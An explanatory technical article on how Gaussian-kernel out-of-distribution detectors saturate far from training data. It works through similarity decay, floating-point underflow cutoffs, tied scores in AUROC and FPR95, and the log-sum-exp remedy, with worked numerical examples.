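# Gaussian kernel saturation and out-of-distribution detection in AI systems

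## How does a Gaussian kernel detect unfamiliar inputs?

A Gaussian kernel, or radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is a formula that turns the distance between two points into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Identical points score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the points move apart. A detector can use this score for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It stores training examples, measures how similar each new input is to them, and raises a warning when the similarity is low. Far from the stored examples, the score is so near 0 that it barely changes with distance. This is called saturation, and it gives mildly strange and wildly strange inputs almost the same score.

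The techniques behind this method are decades old. Broomhead and Lowe (1988) built neural networks from radial basis functions in *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*. In the 1990s, support vector machines and other kernel methods made the Gaussian kernel a standard tool.

### Why a model needs a separate warning

A trained model returns an answer to any input in the right format, even when its training gave it no basis for one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with a model fitted to a sine curve between −π and π. The model does well inside that range, where it interpolates between known values. Outside it, the predictions drift away from the true curve, and the predicted value alone does not indicate the error.

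A model's own confidence is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, neural networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) cites a stronger result, that classifiers with ReLU units can have arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. ReLU units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the gaps between its class scores therefore usually keep growing, and the softmax step converts a large gap into near-certainty.

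Large models have a similar problem. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2025 experiment in which researchers showed Claude, Anthropic's model, increasingly blurred copies of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and asked where it was. Claude's answers shifted from the correct bridge to Lake Como in Italy, while its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

Engineers add a detector, and the system uses its output to choose whether to use the prediction, abstain, or hand the input to something safer. Concern about unfamiliar inputs goes back at least to the early 1990s, when Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* named them as an important source of errors for networks in routine industrial use. The test case in the journal version was monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

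Valdenegro-Toro argues that a second classifier trained on examples of strange inputs will probably do very well on the types it was trained on and fail on others, because there is no limit to the kinds of input the original model has never seen. The original model's training data are a fixed set, so a detector can measure an input's distance from them without guessing what unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

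### The parts of a detector

A kernel detector starts from a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the input. Most detectors use a network's internal activations instead of an image's raw pixels, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. The space of these activation vectors is called the feature space. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a penultimate layer with roughly 1,000 dimensions.

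The reference points are either stored training examples or a summary of them, commonly one average vector (a class centre) for each class. A different sample of training data gives different reference points, which can change whether a borderline input is flagged as unfamiliar. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* examines this uncertainty in the detector, which is separate from the model's own uncertainty.

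The detector then reduces the comparison to a single score and checks it against a threshold to decide whether the input is OOD. Engineers can set the threshold without any OOD data. They score a held-out batch of in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from the same source as the training data. As *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes, they usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts about 95% of these inputs and the rest are false alarms.

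*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is the probability density of OOD inputs at a point divided by the density of in-distribution inputs there. A kernel detector has information only about the in-distribution density. Its ranking would be ideal if it measured that density perfectly and OOD inputs were spread evenly over the space. Real OOD inputs seldom are, so the detector has some error even without saturation.

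### The kernel and two simple scores

For an input with feature vector x and a reference point r, the Gaussian kernel is

k(x, r) = exp(−‖x − r‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − r‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and σ is the bandwidth, the distance scale on which the similarity falls. At a distance of one bandwidth the similarity is 0.61, and at two it is 0.14. A small σ makes the detector strict, because an input must then lie very close to a reference point to count as familiar.

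Much software writes the Gaussian kernel as exp(−γ‖x − r‖²), with γ = 1/(2σ²), so a bandwidth σ of 1 corresponds to γ = 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.1 to γ = 50. According to the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, the default γ in *sklearn.metrics.pairwise.rbf_kernel* is one divided by the number of features. For the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), that gives γ = 1/3 and a similarity of about 0.72. Conventions for σ differ, so it is easy to get a bandwidth wrong. The library's user guide, in Debian's *metrics.rst*, uses γ = 1/σ², which makes σ about 1.4 times as large for the same kernel.

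A detector with several reference points has to combine several similarities. The two simplest ways are to keep the largest or to add them up. In a one-dimensional example, the kernel has a bandwidth of 1 and the reference points are at 0, 1 and 5. Three in-distribution inputs are at 0.5, 3 and 5.2, and two OOD inputs are at 7 and 12.

| Input | Source | Similarity to 0 | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 5 | Largest | Sum |
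|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | in-distribution | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.000 | 0.882 | 1.765 |
| 3 | in-distribution | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 5.2 | in-distribution | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 7 | OOD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 12 | OOD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Which input is the most familiar depends on the score. The largest similarity is highest for 5.2, which almost coincides with a reference point. The sum is higher in crowded regions, so it is highest for 0.5, which has two reference points nearby. Inputs 3 and 7 both lie two units from their nearest reference point, so their largest similarity is the same, but the sum is higher for 3 because it has additional neighbours.

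Some detectors use the largest similarity, and others use the sum. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which trains a network and scores each input by its largest similarity to any class centre. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) includes a version of DUQ, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, implements it with 512-dimensional class centres and a length scale of 0.1. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) describes the sum divided by the number of training points, which ranks inputs in the same order as the sum itself. Up to a constant factor, this average is a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how densely the training data lie around a point.

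An input's largest similarity to any reference point depends on the kernel's bandwidth as well as on distance. An input two units from its nearest reference point scores 0.14 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.61 with a bandwidth of 2. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest reading this score as the probability that an input is not OOD, which seems too strong. Unless someone has checked the score against data, it is safer to use it to rank inputs and choose a threshold for calling them OOD.

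### How researchers measure detection

Two metrics are most common in the literature. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. Paplhám and colleagues give an easier equivalent definition, the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

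The three in-distribution and two OOD inputs above make six pairs, each with one input of each kind. When the score is the largest similarity, the input at 12 scores below all three in-distribution inputs, which gives three points. The input at 7 scores below those at 0.5 and 5.2, which gives two more, and ties with the one at 3, which gives half a point. The AUROC is therefore 5.5/6, or about 92%. When the score is the sum of the similarities, the input at 7 also scores below the one at 3, and the AUROC is 100%. Neither calculation compares the two OOD inputs with each other.

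*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. The second metric, FPR95, therefore uses a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets 95%. In the example, the detector must accept all three in-distribution inputs to reach at least 95%. If the score is the largest similarity, this requires a threshold of 0.135, which also accepts the OOD input at 7, so FPR95 is 50%. If the score is the sum of the similarities, FPR95 is 0%.

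FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and papers differ in which inputs they count as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. So did the first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) switched the roles, and Paplhám and colleagues also count OOD inputs as positive. FPR95 then measures the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, a detector that uses the largest similarity must also flag the familiar input at 3 to catch both OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is 33% under this convention instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

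### Near and far

Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. Valdenegro-Toro defines near-OOD inputs as those close to the training data in feature space and far-OOD inputs as those far from it, and describes the far ones as very easy to detect. Results on image benchmarks mostly agree. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The detector's score is not a Gaussian kernel, but its results follow the typical pattern. When the familiar data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the detector reaches an AUROC of 100% against handwritten digits. Against CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, it reaches 91.8%, with an FPR95 of 37%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls near-OOD the hardest regime and the one most relevant to safety.

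Zhang and colleagues assigned the benchmark's "near" and "far" labels without measuring distance. For CIFAR-10, they sorted the OOD sets by what the images show, labelling other objects "near" and digits, textures and scenery "far". They found this ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they went by how well existing detectors performed on each set. A "far" set for ImageNet is therefore one on which existing detectors did well, and good results on it do not establish that its images lie far from the training data in any particular network's feature space.

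What counts as unfamiliar depends on the purpose. Valdenegro-Toro treats a dog breed missing from the training photographs as out-of-distribution, while Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the correct label is still "dog". A kernel detector doesn't have the correct label when a new input arrives, and its score depends on distance in feature space, whatever the cause.

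In the worked example, 7 is a near-OOD input and 12 is a far one. An input at 40 would be five times as far from its nearest reference point as 12 is, but its row in the table would also be 0.000 in every column. A threshold of 0.1 flags both inputs, and the scores in the table don't show that 40 is much farther away.

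## Why does the similarity fall to zero, and how far away does this happen?

The zeros for inputs 12 and 40 come from rounding to three decimal places. Input 12 lies seven bandwidths from its nearest reference point, and its similarity is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Input 40 lies 35 bandwidths away, with a similarity of about 10⁻²⁶⁶. A 64-bit floating-point number can represent either value, but in 32-bit the second becomes exactly 0.

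### How fast the similarity falls

The kernel depends only on the distance measured in bandwidths. If an input lies t bandwidths from a reference point, its similarity is exp(−t²/2).

| Distance | Similarity | Steepness (fall per bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3σ | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 5σ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10σ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 40σ | e⁻⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻³⁴⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴⁶ |

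The similarity falls this fast because the formula squares the distance before taking the exponential. Doubling the distance multiplies the exponent by four, which raises the similarity to the fourth power. Each extra bandwidth of distance also divides the similarity by a larger factor than the one before. Going from 1σ to 2σ divides it by about 4.5, and going from 10σ to 11σ divides it by about 36,000.

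These distances can be short in ordinary units. With a bandwidth of 0.1, an input half a unit away is already at 5σ. The Gaussian kernel is also called the "squared exponential", and its bandwidth is often called a lengthscale. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, describe it as probably the most popular kernel in machine learning and object that packages such as GPy and scikit-learn use it by default. They object to its extreme smoothness when it is used for regression, which is a separate problem from the fast fall in similarity.

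### The slope vanishes too

A tiny score could still be useful if it kept changing noticeably with distance. Differentiating the kernel with respect to the distance d shows that it doesn't:

dk/dd = −(d/σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

The factor d/σ² grows in proportion to distance, but the exponential shrinks much faster, so their product, the size of the slope, goes to zero. The slope is steepest at d = σ, where the derivative of d · exp(−d²/2σ²) is zero. There the similarity falls at a rate of 0.61/σ.

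The slope is also zero at d = 0, so the kernel is flat both at the reference point and far away from it. *LaplacianFormer* (2026), which proposes a different kernel for a neural network's attention layers, derives the same expression for vectors of any length. It addresses the problem at small distances, where the Gaussian kernel barely separates almost identical vectors, while OOD detection mostly has problems at large distances.

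If an input 1σ away moves 0.1σ farther, its similarity drops from 0.607 to 0.546, which most detectors would register. If it starts at 10σ, the same move lowers its similarity by only 1.2 × 10⁻²². The second drop is proportionally much larger (63% against 10%), which is why taking logarithms can recover the distance. But a detector that compares raw scores with a fixed threshold relies on absolute differences, so it would miss the second move.

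A distance defined from the kernel flattens in the same way. The usual formula is √(2 − 2k), which gives 0.89 for points one bandwidth apart, 1.32 for two and 1.41 for three. It never exceeds √2, about 1.414, however far apart the points are. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) plots the distance induced by a Gaussian kernel and describes it as growing quickly for small differences and saturating for large ones.

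### When a small similarity counts as zero

Mathematically, the similarity never reaches 0, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. It keeps falling with distance, so a farther input always has a lower similarity to a given reference point than a nearer one.

More often, it means that the similarity is too small to matter. How far away that happens depends on what it is compared with. Solving the kernel formula for distance shows that the similarity to a single reference point falls below a value τ at

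d = σ√(2 ln(1/τ))

The similarity falls to τ = 0.1 at a distance of 2.1σ, to 0.001 at 3.7σ, and to one in a million at 5.3σ. Here τ can be a detector's threshold or the size of the random error in its score. If the error is around 0.001, the similarity beyond 3.7σ is smaller than the error, so the score isn't a reliable guide to which of two inputs in that range is farther away, even with more precise arithmetic.

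This distance grows slowly as reference points are added, even though their similarities are summed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sum for a Gaussian-kernel monitor that marks out the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate. If all N reference points have the same bandwidth σ, the sum is below τ once the nearest point is more than σ√(2 ln(N/τ)) away. N has little effect on this distance because it enters only through a logarithm inside a square root. For τ = 0.1, the distance is 2.1σ with one reference point and would be 5.6σ with the 622,110 points in the paper's aviation data.

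### When the computer stores an exact zero

In the third sense, the computed similarity is exactly 0. A computer stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16, 32 or 64, and each format has a smallest positive number it can represent. If a result is too small for the format, the computer replaces it with 0, which is called underflow.

The distance at which this happens follows from the floating-point standard published by IEEE (2019), the engineering association. A format with p bits of precision and a largest exponent emax has a smallest positive number of 2^(1 − emax) × 2^(1 − p). For 32-bit numbers, p is 24 and emax is 127, so the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The default rule is to round to the nearest available number, and an exact tie between 0 and this smallest number goes to 0. A similarity of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ or less therefore becomes 0. Setting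 exp(−d²/2σ²) equal to 2⁻¹⁵⁰ gives

d = σ√(2 × 150 × ln 2) ≈ 14.4σ

The same steps give the other distances in the table. The last column is for detectors that store 1 − k instead of k.

| Format | Precision (bits) | Smallest positive number | k becomes exactly 0 | 1 − k becomes exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9σ | 4.1σ |
| 32-bit | 24 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 14.4σ | 5.9σ |
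| 64-bit | 53 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 38.6σ | 8.7σ |

Existing implementations of the exponential function match the derivation. Sun Microsystems' 64-bit version, *e_exp.c* (2004), treats any exponent below −745.133 as underflow, and Taylor's 32-bit version, *e_expf.c* (1993), has its cutoff at −103.972. These cutoffs are −1075 ln 2 and −150 ln 2, which correspond to distances of 38.6σ and 14.4σ. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists −744 and −103 because it uses the logarithm of the smallest positive number rather than of half that number. This changes the distances by less than 0.1σ.

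On some systems, the similarity reaches zero at a shorter distance. The smallest numbers in each format, known as subnormal numbers, have fewer significant digits and can be slow to process, so some hardware and software replace them with 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, this moves the cutoff from 14.4σ to 13.2σ. It matters more in 16-bit arithmetic, where the cutoff moves from 5.9σ to 4.4σ.

The 16-bit row matters in practice because people widely use that format for computation, although the standard defines it only for storage, according to *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020). A detector could also compute a similarity correctly in 32 bits and then lose it by saving the result in 16. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, avoids most of this underflow because it uses more of its bits for the exponent. According to Blanchard and colleagues, its smallest normal number is the same as that of the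 32-bit format, so k doesn't underflow until about 13.2σ. However, bfloat16 has only 8 bits of precision, so 1 − k becomes exactly 1 at 3.5σ.

*Kernel-SDF* (2026), a library that estimates the distance to the nearest surface, is more accurate with a smaller kernel scale, but the smaller scale makes the similarities underflow. To prevent this, the library multiplies every similarity by a large factor based on the nearest distance. It can include this factor in the exponent before taking the exponential, which matters because a similarity that has already underflowed to 0 stays 0 when multiplied.

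Overflow, where a number is too large for its format, can be worse for a detector than underflow. Software often computes squared distance as ‖x‖² + ‖r‖² − 2x·r. If these terms overflow, the computer may subtract infinity from infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN). *Errpedia* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of numerical tests for vector search software, notes that ordered comparisons with NaN are always false. A detector that raises an alarm when the similarity is below its threshold would then miss the input, even if it is extremely far away. In 16-bit arithmetic, this can start when a vector's length ‖x‖ reaches 256, which for 1,000 features means a typical value of about 8.

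### Why 1 − k goes flat sooner

Many detectors report 1 − k, so that a higher score means a more unusual input. In exact arithmetic this only reverses the ranking, but in a computer it also loses most of the range over which scores can be told apart, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1.

In the 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the computer rounds 1 − k to exactly 1 when k is at most half that gap, or 2⁻²⁵. The kernel falls to 2⁻²⁵ at 5.9σ. At that distance k is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which the 32-bit format can still store, and k doesn't round to zero until about 14.4σ. In the 64-bit format the gap is 2⁻⁵³, so 1 − k rounds to 1 when k falls to 2⁻⁵⁴, at 8.7σ. Storing k in 32 bits therefore preserves differences much farther out than storing 1 − k in 64 bits.

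It doesn't help to store 1 − k and subtract it from 1 again later. After the rounding, the answer is 0.

Deng and colleagues found this kind of rounding in a real system, although with a different formula and at very small distances. The graph database Neo4j converts a squared distance D into a similarity of 1/(1 + D). In one test, the database held ten exact copies of the query and other vectors at tiny but nonzero distances. When D is about 10⁻¹⁶, 1 + D rounds to 1 at 32-bit precision, so a near copy gets the same similarity as an exact one. Neo4j returned ten results with a similarity of 1, and none of them was an exact copy. Five of the 20 systems they evaluated failed at least some of the tests of this type of conversion. They advise ranking by the original distance and converting to a similarity afterwards.

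Christensen and colleagues had a related problem with familiar inputs. To combine similarities, their monitor multiplies the values of 1 − k and subtracts the product from 1. When an input has many close neighbours, the product is so small that the score rounds to exactly 1. This happened for 26.3% of their evaluation samples when they computed the score directly, so no threshold could separate those samples from one another. They fixed this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying.

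### An example with three reference points

Take reference points at −1, 0 and 1, a bandwidth of 1, and test inputs at 5, 10 and 50. The input at 5 is 6, 5 and 4 bandwidths from the three points, so its kernel sum is

e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻¹²·⁵ + e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.000000015 + 0.0000037 + 0.0003355 ≈ 0.000339

The nearest reference point contributes about 99% of this sum, and more than 99.99% for the input at 10. The sum therefore nearly equals the largest similarity when the input is far from the data.

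| Input | Exact sum | Sum stored in 32-bit | Sum stored in 64-bit | 1 − sum, in either format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99966 |
| 10 | 2.58 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.58 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.58 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| 50 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵²² | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For comparison, an input at 0 has a sum of 2.21, so 1 − sum is negative there (−1.21), though it still ranks inputs.

The stored sum ranks all three test inputs correctly, even in 32 bits, but subtracting it from 1 ties the inputs at 10 and 50. The sum itself rounds to zero farther out, 14.4 bandwidths beyond the reference point at 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and 38.6 beyond it in 64-bit. An input at 20 would therefore have a 32-bit sum of zero, like the input at 50, but a 64-bit sum of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

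## Does saturation prevent detection or only ranking?

A detector whose 32-bit sum is zero for the inputs at distances 20 and 50 still flags both, because any threshold that rejects unfamiliar inputs is above zero. Saturation at large distances therefore doesn't prevent detection, as long as familiar inputs score above the lowest similarity the detector can store. The detector does lose the ranking of the flagged inputs unless an engineer works with logarithms from the start.

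### The same ranking as nearest-neighbour distance

Let D be the distance from an input to its nearest reference point. That point also has the largest similarity to the input, so a detector that keeps the largest similarity computes exp(−D²/2σ²). This value falls as D grows, so sorting inputs by largest similarity reverses their order by D.

AUROC depends only on this order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves it unchanged (Gneiting and Walz, 2019, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*). In exact arithmetic, the largest-similarity detector therefore has the same AUROC as a detector that uses nearest-neighbour distance, whatever the data. Their FPR95 is also the same, because each threshold on similarity corresponds to a threshold on distance. In the first worked example, the familiar inputs are 0.5, 2 and 0.2 from their nearest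 reference points, and the OOD inputs are 2 and 7 away. Those distances give an AUROC of 5.5/6, the same 92% as the similarities.

The bandwidth drops out as well. If the feature vectors stay fixed and a different σ changes this detector's AUROC, the cause is rounding.

The equivalence requires one bandwidth for all reference points. If each class has its own bandwidth, a distant class with a wide kernel can have a higher similarity than a nearby class with a narrow one. The equivalence also doesn't hold for the kernel sum, which separated inputs 3 and 7 in the first worked example.

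### What ties do to AUROC

Rounding can turn small differences into ties, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half a success. Take the three reference points at −1, 0 and 1 again, with a bandwidth of 1 and a 32-bit sum. Let the familiar inputs be 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the near-OOD inputs 20 and 25, and the far-OOD inputs 50 and 100. The sum is exactly 0 for all four OOD inputs but positive for the familiar ones. The detector therefore ranks all 12 pairs of familiar and OOD inputs correctly, for an AUROC of 100%. But all four pairs of near-OOD and far-OOD inputs tie, so the AUROC for telling those two groups apart is 50%, no better than chance. Nearest-neighbour distance would score 100% on both tasks.

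Saturation harms detection only when some familiar inputs also have a similarity of 0. If every OOD input has a similarity of 0 and so does a share p of the familiar ones, the AUROC is 1 − p/2. When p is 10%, the AUROC is still 95%. But only 90% of familiar inputs then score above 0, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them must also accept every OOD input, and FPR95 is 100%.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) proposes a stricter metric, "conservative AUC", which gives ties no credit. It would be 90% in the case above and 0% for the near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. AUROC exceeds conservative AUC by half the share of tied pairs, so reporting both shows how much of the AUROC comes from ties. The two metrics are equal in the paper's published results, but the researchers had seen models whose confidences were indistinguishable at limited precision.

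Ties have distorted real evaluations. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that storing a classifier's raw outputs in 16 bits to save disk space made its confidence scores much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The scores did not come from a Gaussian kernel, but many had rounded to exactly 1, as 1 − k does when k is very small. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for this task was 69.3% in 16-bit arithmetic, 85.9% in 32-bit and 94.9% in 64-bit. Rounding affected 92%, 82% and 2% of the inputs respectively. A smaller convolutional network, which was less confident, had the same AUROC in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit.

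Even without rounding, a detector with a high AUROC can be poor at telling OOD inputs apart. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares three detectors, including one that uses distances in feature space, on models trained on CIFAR-10. Each detector separated familiar images well from every type of OOD image, but the scores for the different OOD types overlapped heavily. Classifiers that tried to identify the type from the scores did much worse. Different types of OOD image can lie at similar distances from the training data, so more precise arithmetic would not necessarily have helped.

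### The case for a flat floor

For many purposes, it is enough to detect that an input is unlike anything in the training data. A medical scanner that receives a photograph of a car should reject it whether the photograph is 20 or 50 bandwidths from that data.

Because Gaussian kernel similarities approach zero far from the data, it is also possible to prove that a classifier rejects every sufficiently distant input. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) do this in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*. A support vector machine adds a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of kernel similarities and accepts the input if the total is positive. Far from the data, only the bias remains, so the region the machine accepts is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. If the bias is positive, the machine accepts every sufficiently distant input. Ordinary training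 can produce either sign, so they changed the training to force a negative bias.

The same reasoning applies to a kernel sum with a threshold above zero. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) proves a general version for non-negative weighted sums of functions that decrease away from the training data. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) treats saturation near 0 as a built-in strength of its networks, because an input far from every learned centre has similarities that are all close to 0, and that pattern identifies it as OOD.

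Some engineers choose a kernel that is exactly 0 beyond its bandwidth. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied when to trust models that predict material properties. They estimated the density of the training data with one such kernel, the Epanechnikov kernel, and rescaled the result to a dissimilarity between 0 and 1, so all sufficiently distant materials get exactly 1.

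They then looked for the threshold that best separated useful predictions from those no better than guessing the average. In 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, the best threshold was 1.00 to two decimal places. This is weaker support for the floor than it seems, because in seven of the 18 the threshold accepted practically every input, which scored best on their metric. In the other 11, the threshold did reject inputs, and the detector relied mostly on whether a material was at or very near the floor.

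Averaging bounded scores also limits the effect of an outlier. Suppose a monitor averages 1 − k over 1,000 inputs and a sensor fault puts one of them 1,000 bandwidths away. The fault changes the average by at most 0.001, whereas it would raise an average of D²/2σ² by about 500.

### When users need order or size

Saturation becomes a problem when someone has to prioritise some alarms over others. If a detector flags 200 inputs with identical scores and an analyst has time to check only 20, the scores don't help the analyst choose which ones. Schultz and colleagues' steel data show a mild version of this. Some iron-based alloys outside the training set are closer to the training data than the copper-based and aluminium-based alloys are, but, as Schultz and colleagues note, this is not evident from their plot of the scores, where the distant groups crowd together near 1.

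Estimating severity also requires ranking the samples. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) studies models that detect security flaws in code. It sorts test samples by their distance from the training data, divides them into ten equal groups and measures the error rate in each to see whether the model fails gradually or suddenly. It uses a distance based on the angle between feature vectors. If a saturated Gaussian kernel were used instead and gave 40% of the samples the same score, four of the ten groups would contain an arbitrary mix of those samples. Their error rates would look alike even if the true error rate rose steeply with distance.

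Saturation also limits how much a score can contribute when a detector combines it with others. *Task-agnostic Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020) estimates a separate density for each channel of a network and adds them with learned weights. Once a channel's value is several bandwidths outside its usual range, its density is practically 0, so moving the value ten times farther out leaves the total unchanged. The method still detected OOD images about as accurately as the best classification-specific detectors of the time, which fits the view that saturation does little harm to detection.

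Saturation also makes a growing shift harder to track. If a camera lens slowly fogs up and its images drift from 6 to 60 bandwidths away, a 32-bit value of 1 − k is exactly 1 throughout. An operator would see the alarm start but couldn't tell from this value that the fault was getting worse.

### Taking the logarithm first

The remedy is to compute the logarithm of the kernel sum without ever storing the tiny sum itself. Call the sum S. The nearest of the n reference points contributes exp(−D²/2σ²), and each of the others contributes something between 0 and that amount. Therefore

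exp(−D²/2σ²) ≤ S ≤ n · exp(−D²/2σ²)

Taking the natural logarithm and reversing the signs gives

D²/2σ² − ln n ≤ −ln S ≤ D²/2σ²

The log-domain score, −ln S, is close to the upper limit when one reference point dominates and equals the lower limit when all n reference points are equally far away. It grows with the square of distance, so it does not saturate until it overflows, which in 32-bit arithmetic happens only at distances above 10¹⁹ bandwidths.

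Multiplying the score by 2, taking the square root and multiplying by σ converts it to a distance. The error from ln n shrinks as the input moves away. With 50,000 reference points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, ln n is 10.8. The estimate is then between 8.9σ and 10σ for an input at 10σ, and between 49.8σ and 50σ for an input at 50σ.

The estimate is never larger than the true nearest-neighbour distance. *Fast Evaluation of Smooth Distance Constraints on Co-Dimensional Geometry* (Madan and Levin, 2021) uses a similar formula to detect collisions between simulated objects. The bias helps there because the simulation reacts slightly before the objects touch. In OOD detection the bias is a disadvantage because it makes an input look slightly more familiar than its nearest-neighbour distance would.

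Computing log(S) in the obvious way doesn't work, because S may already have underflowed. The standard solution is the log-sum-exp method. It starts from the exponents xᵢ = −dᵢ²/2σ², where dᵢ is the distance to reference point i, and finds the largest of them, a. It subtracts a from every exponent before taking exponentials and adds it back at the end:

ln S = a + ln Σ exp(xᵢ − a)

The nearest reference point now contributes exp(0) = 1, so the sum is at least 1. Other terms may still underflow, but only when they are too small to matter. Blanchard and colleagues show that this version is about as accurate as the plain formula where both work, and that it returns a finite result where the plain formula returns minus infinity. The log-sum-exp functions in SciPy and R use this version. Language models depend on the same subtraction. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025)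 explains that practical softmax code subtracts the largest input so that no exponential exceeds 1.

For the input at 50 in the three-point example, the exponents are −1300.5, −1250 and −1200.5. Subtracting the largest leaves −100, −49.5 and 0, whose exponentials are about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, 3 × 10⁻²² and 1. Their sum is 1 to more than 20 digits, so its logarithm is practically 0 and −ln S is 1200.5.

| Input | Nearest distance | Lower limit | −ln S | Upper limit | Distance recovered from −ln S |
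|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6.90 | 7.99 | 8.0 | 3.997 |
| 10 | 9 | 39.40 | 40.50 | 40.5 | 9.000 |
| 50 | 49 | 1199.40 | 1200.50 | 1200.5 | 49.000 |

The log-domain score separates the inputs at 10 and 50, which tied under 1 − S, by 1,160.

### What the logarithm cannot recover

The logarithm of a similarity stored as 0 is minus infinity, whether the input is at 20σ or 50σ. If a system has logged only rounded similarities, an engineer has to go back to the feature vectors to tell these inputs apart. Programmers often avoid the infinity by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm, but this creates a new floor. With a constant of 10⁻¹², the score flattens at about 7.4σ.

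Taking the logarithm also magnifies errors in small sums. If an approximate method computes S with an error of about 0.001, inputs at 5σ and 50σ can both appear about 3.7σ away.

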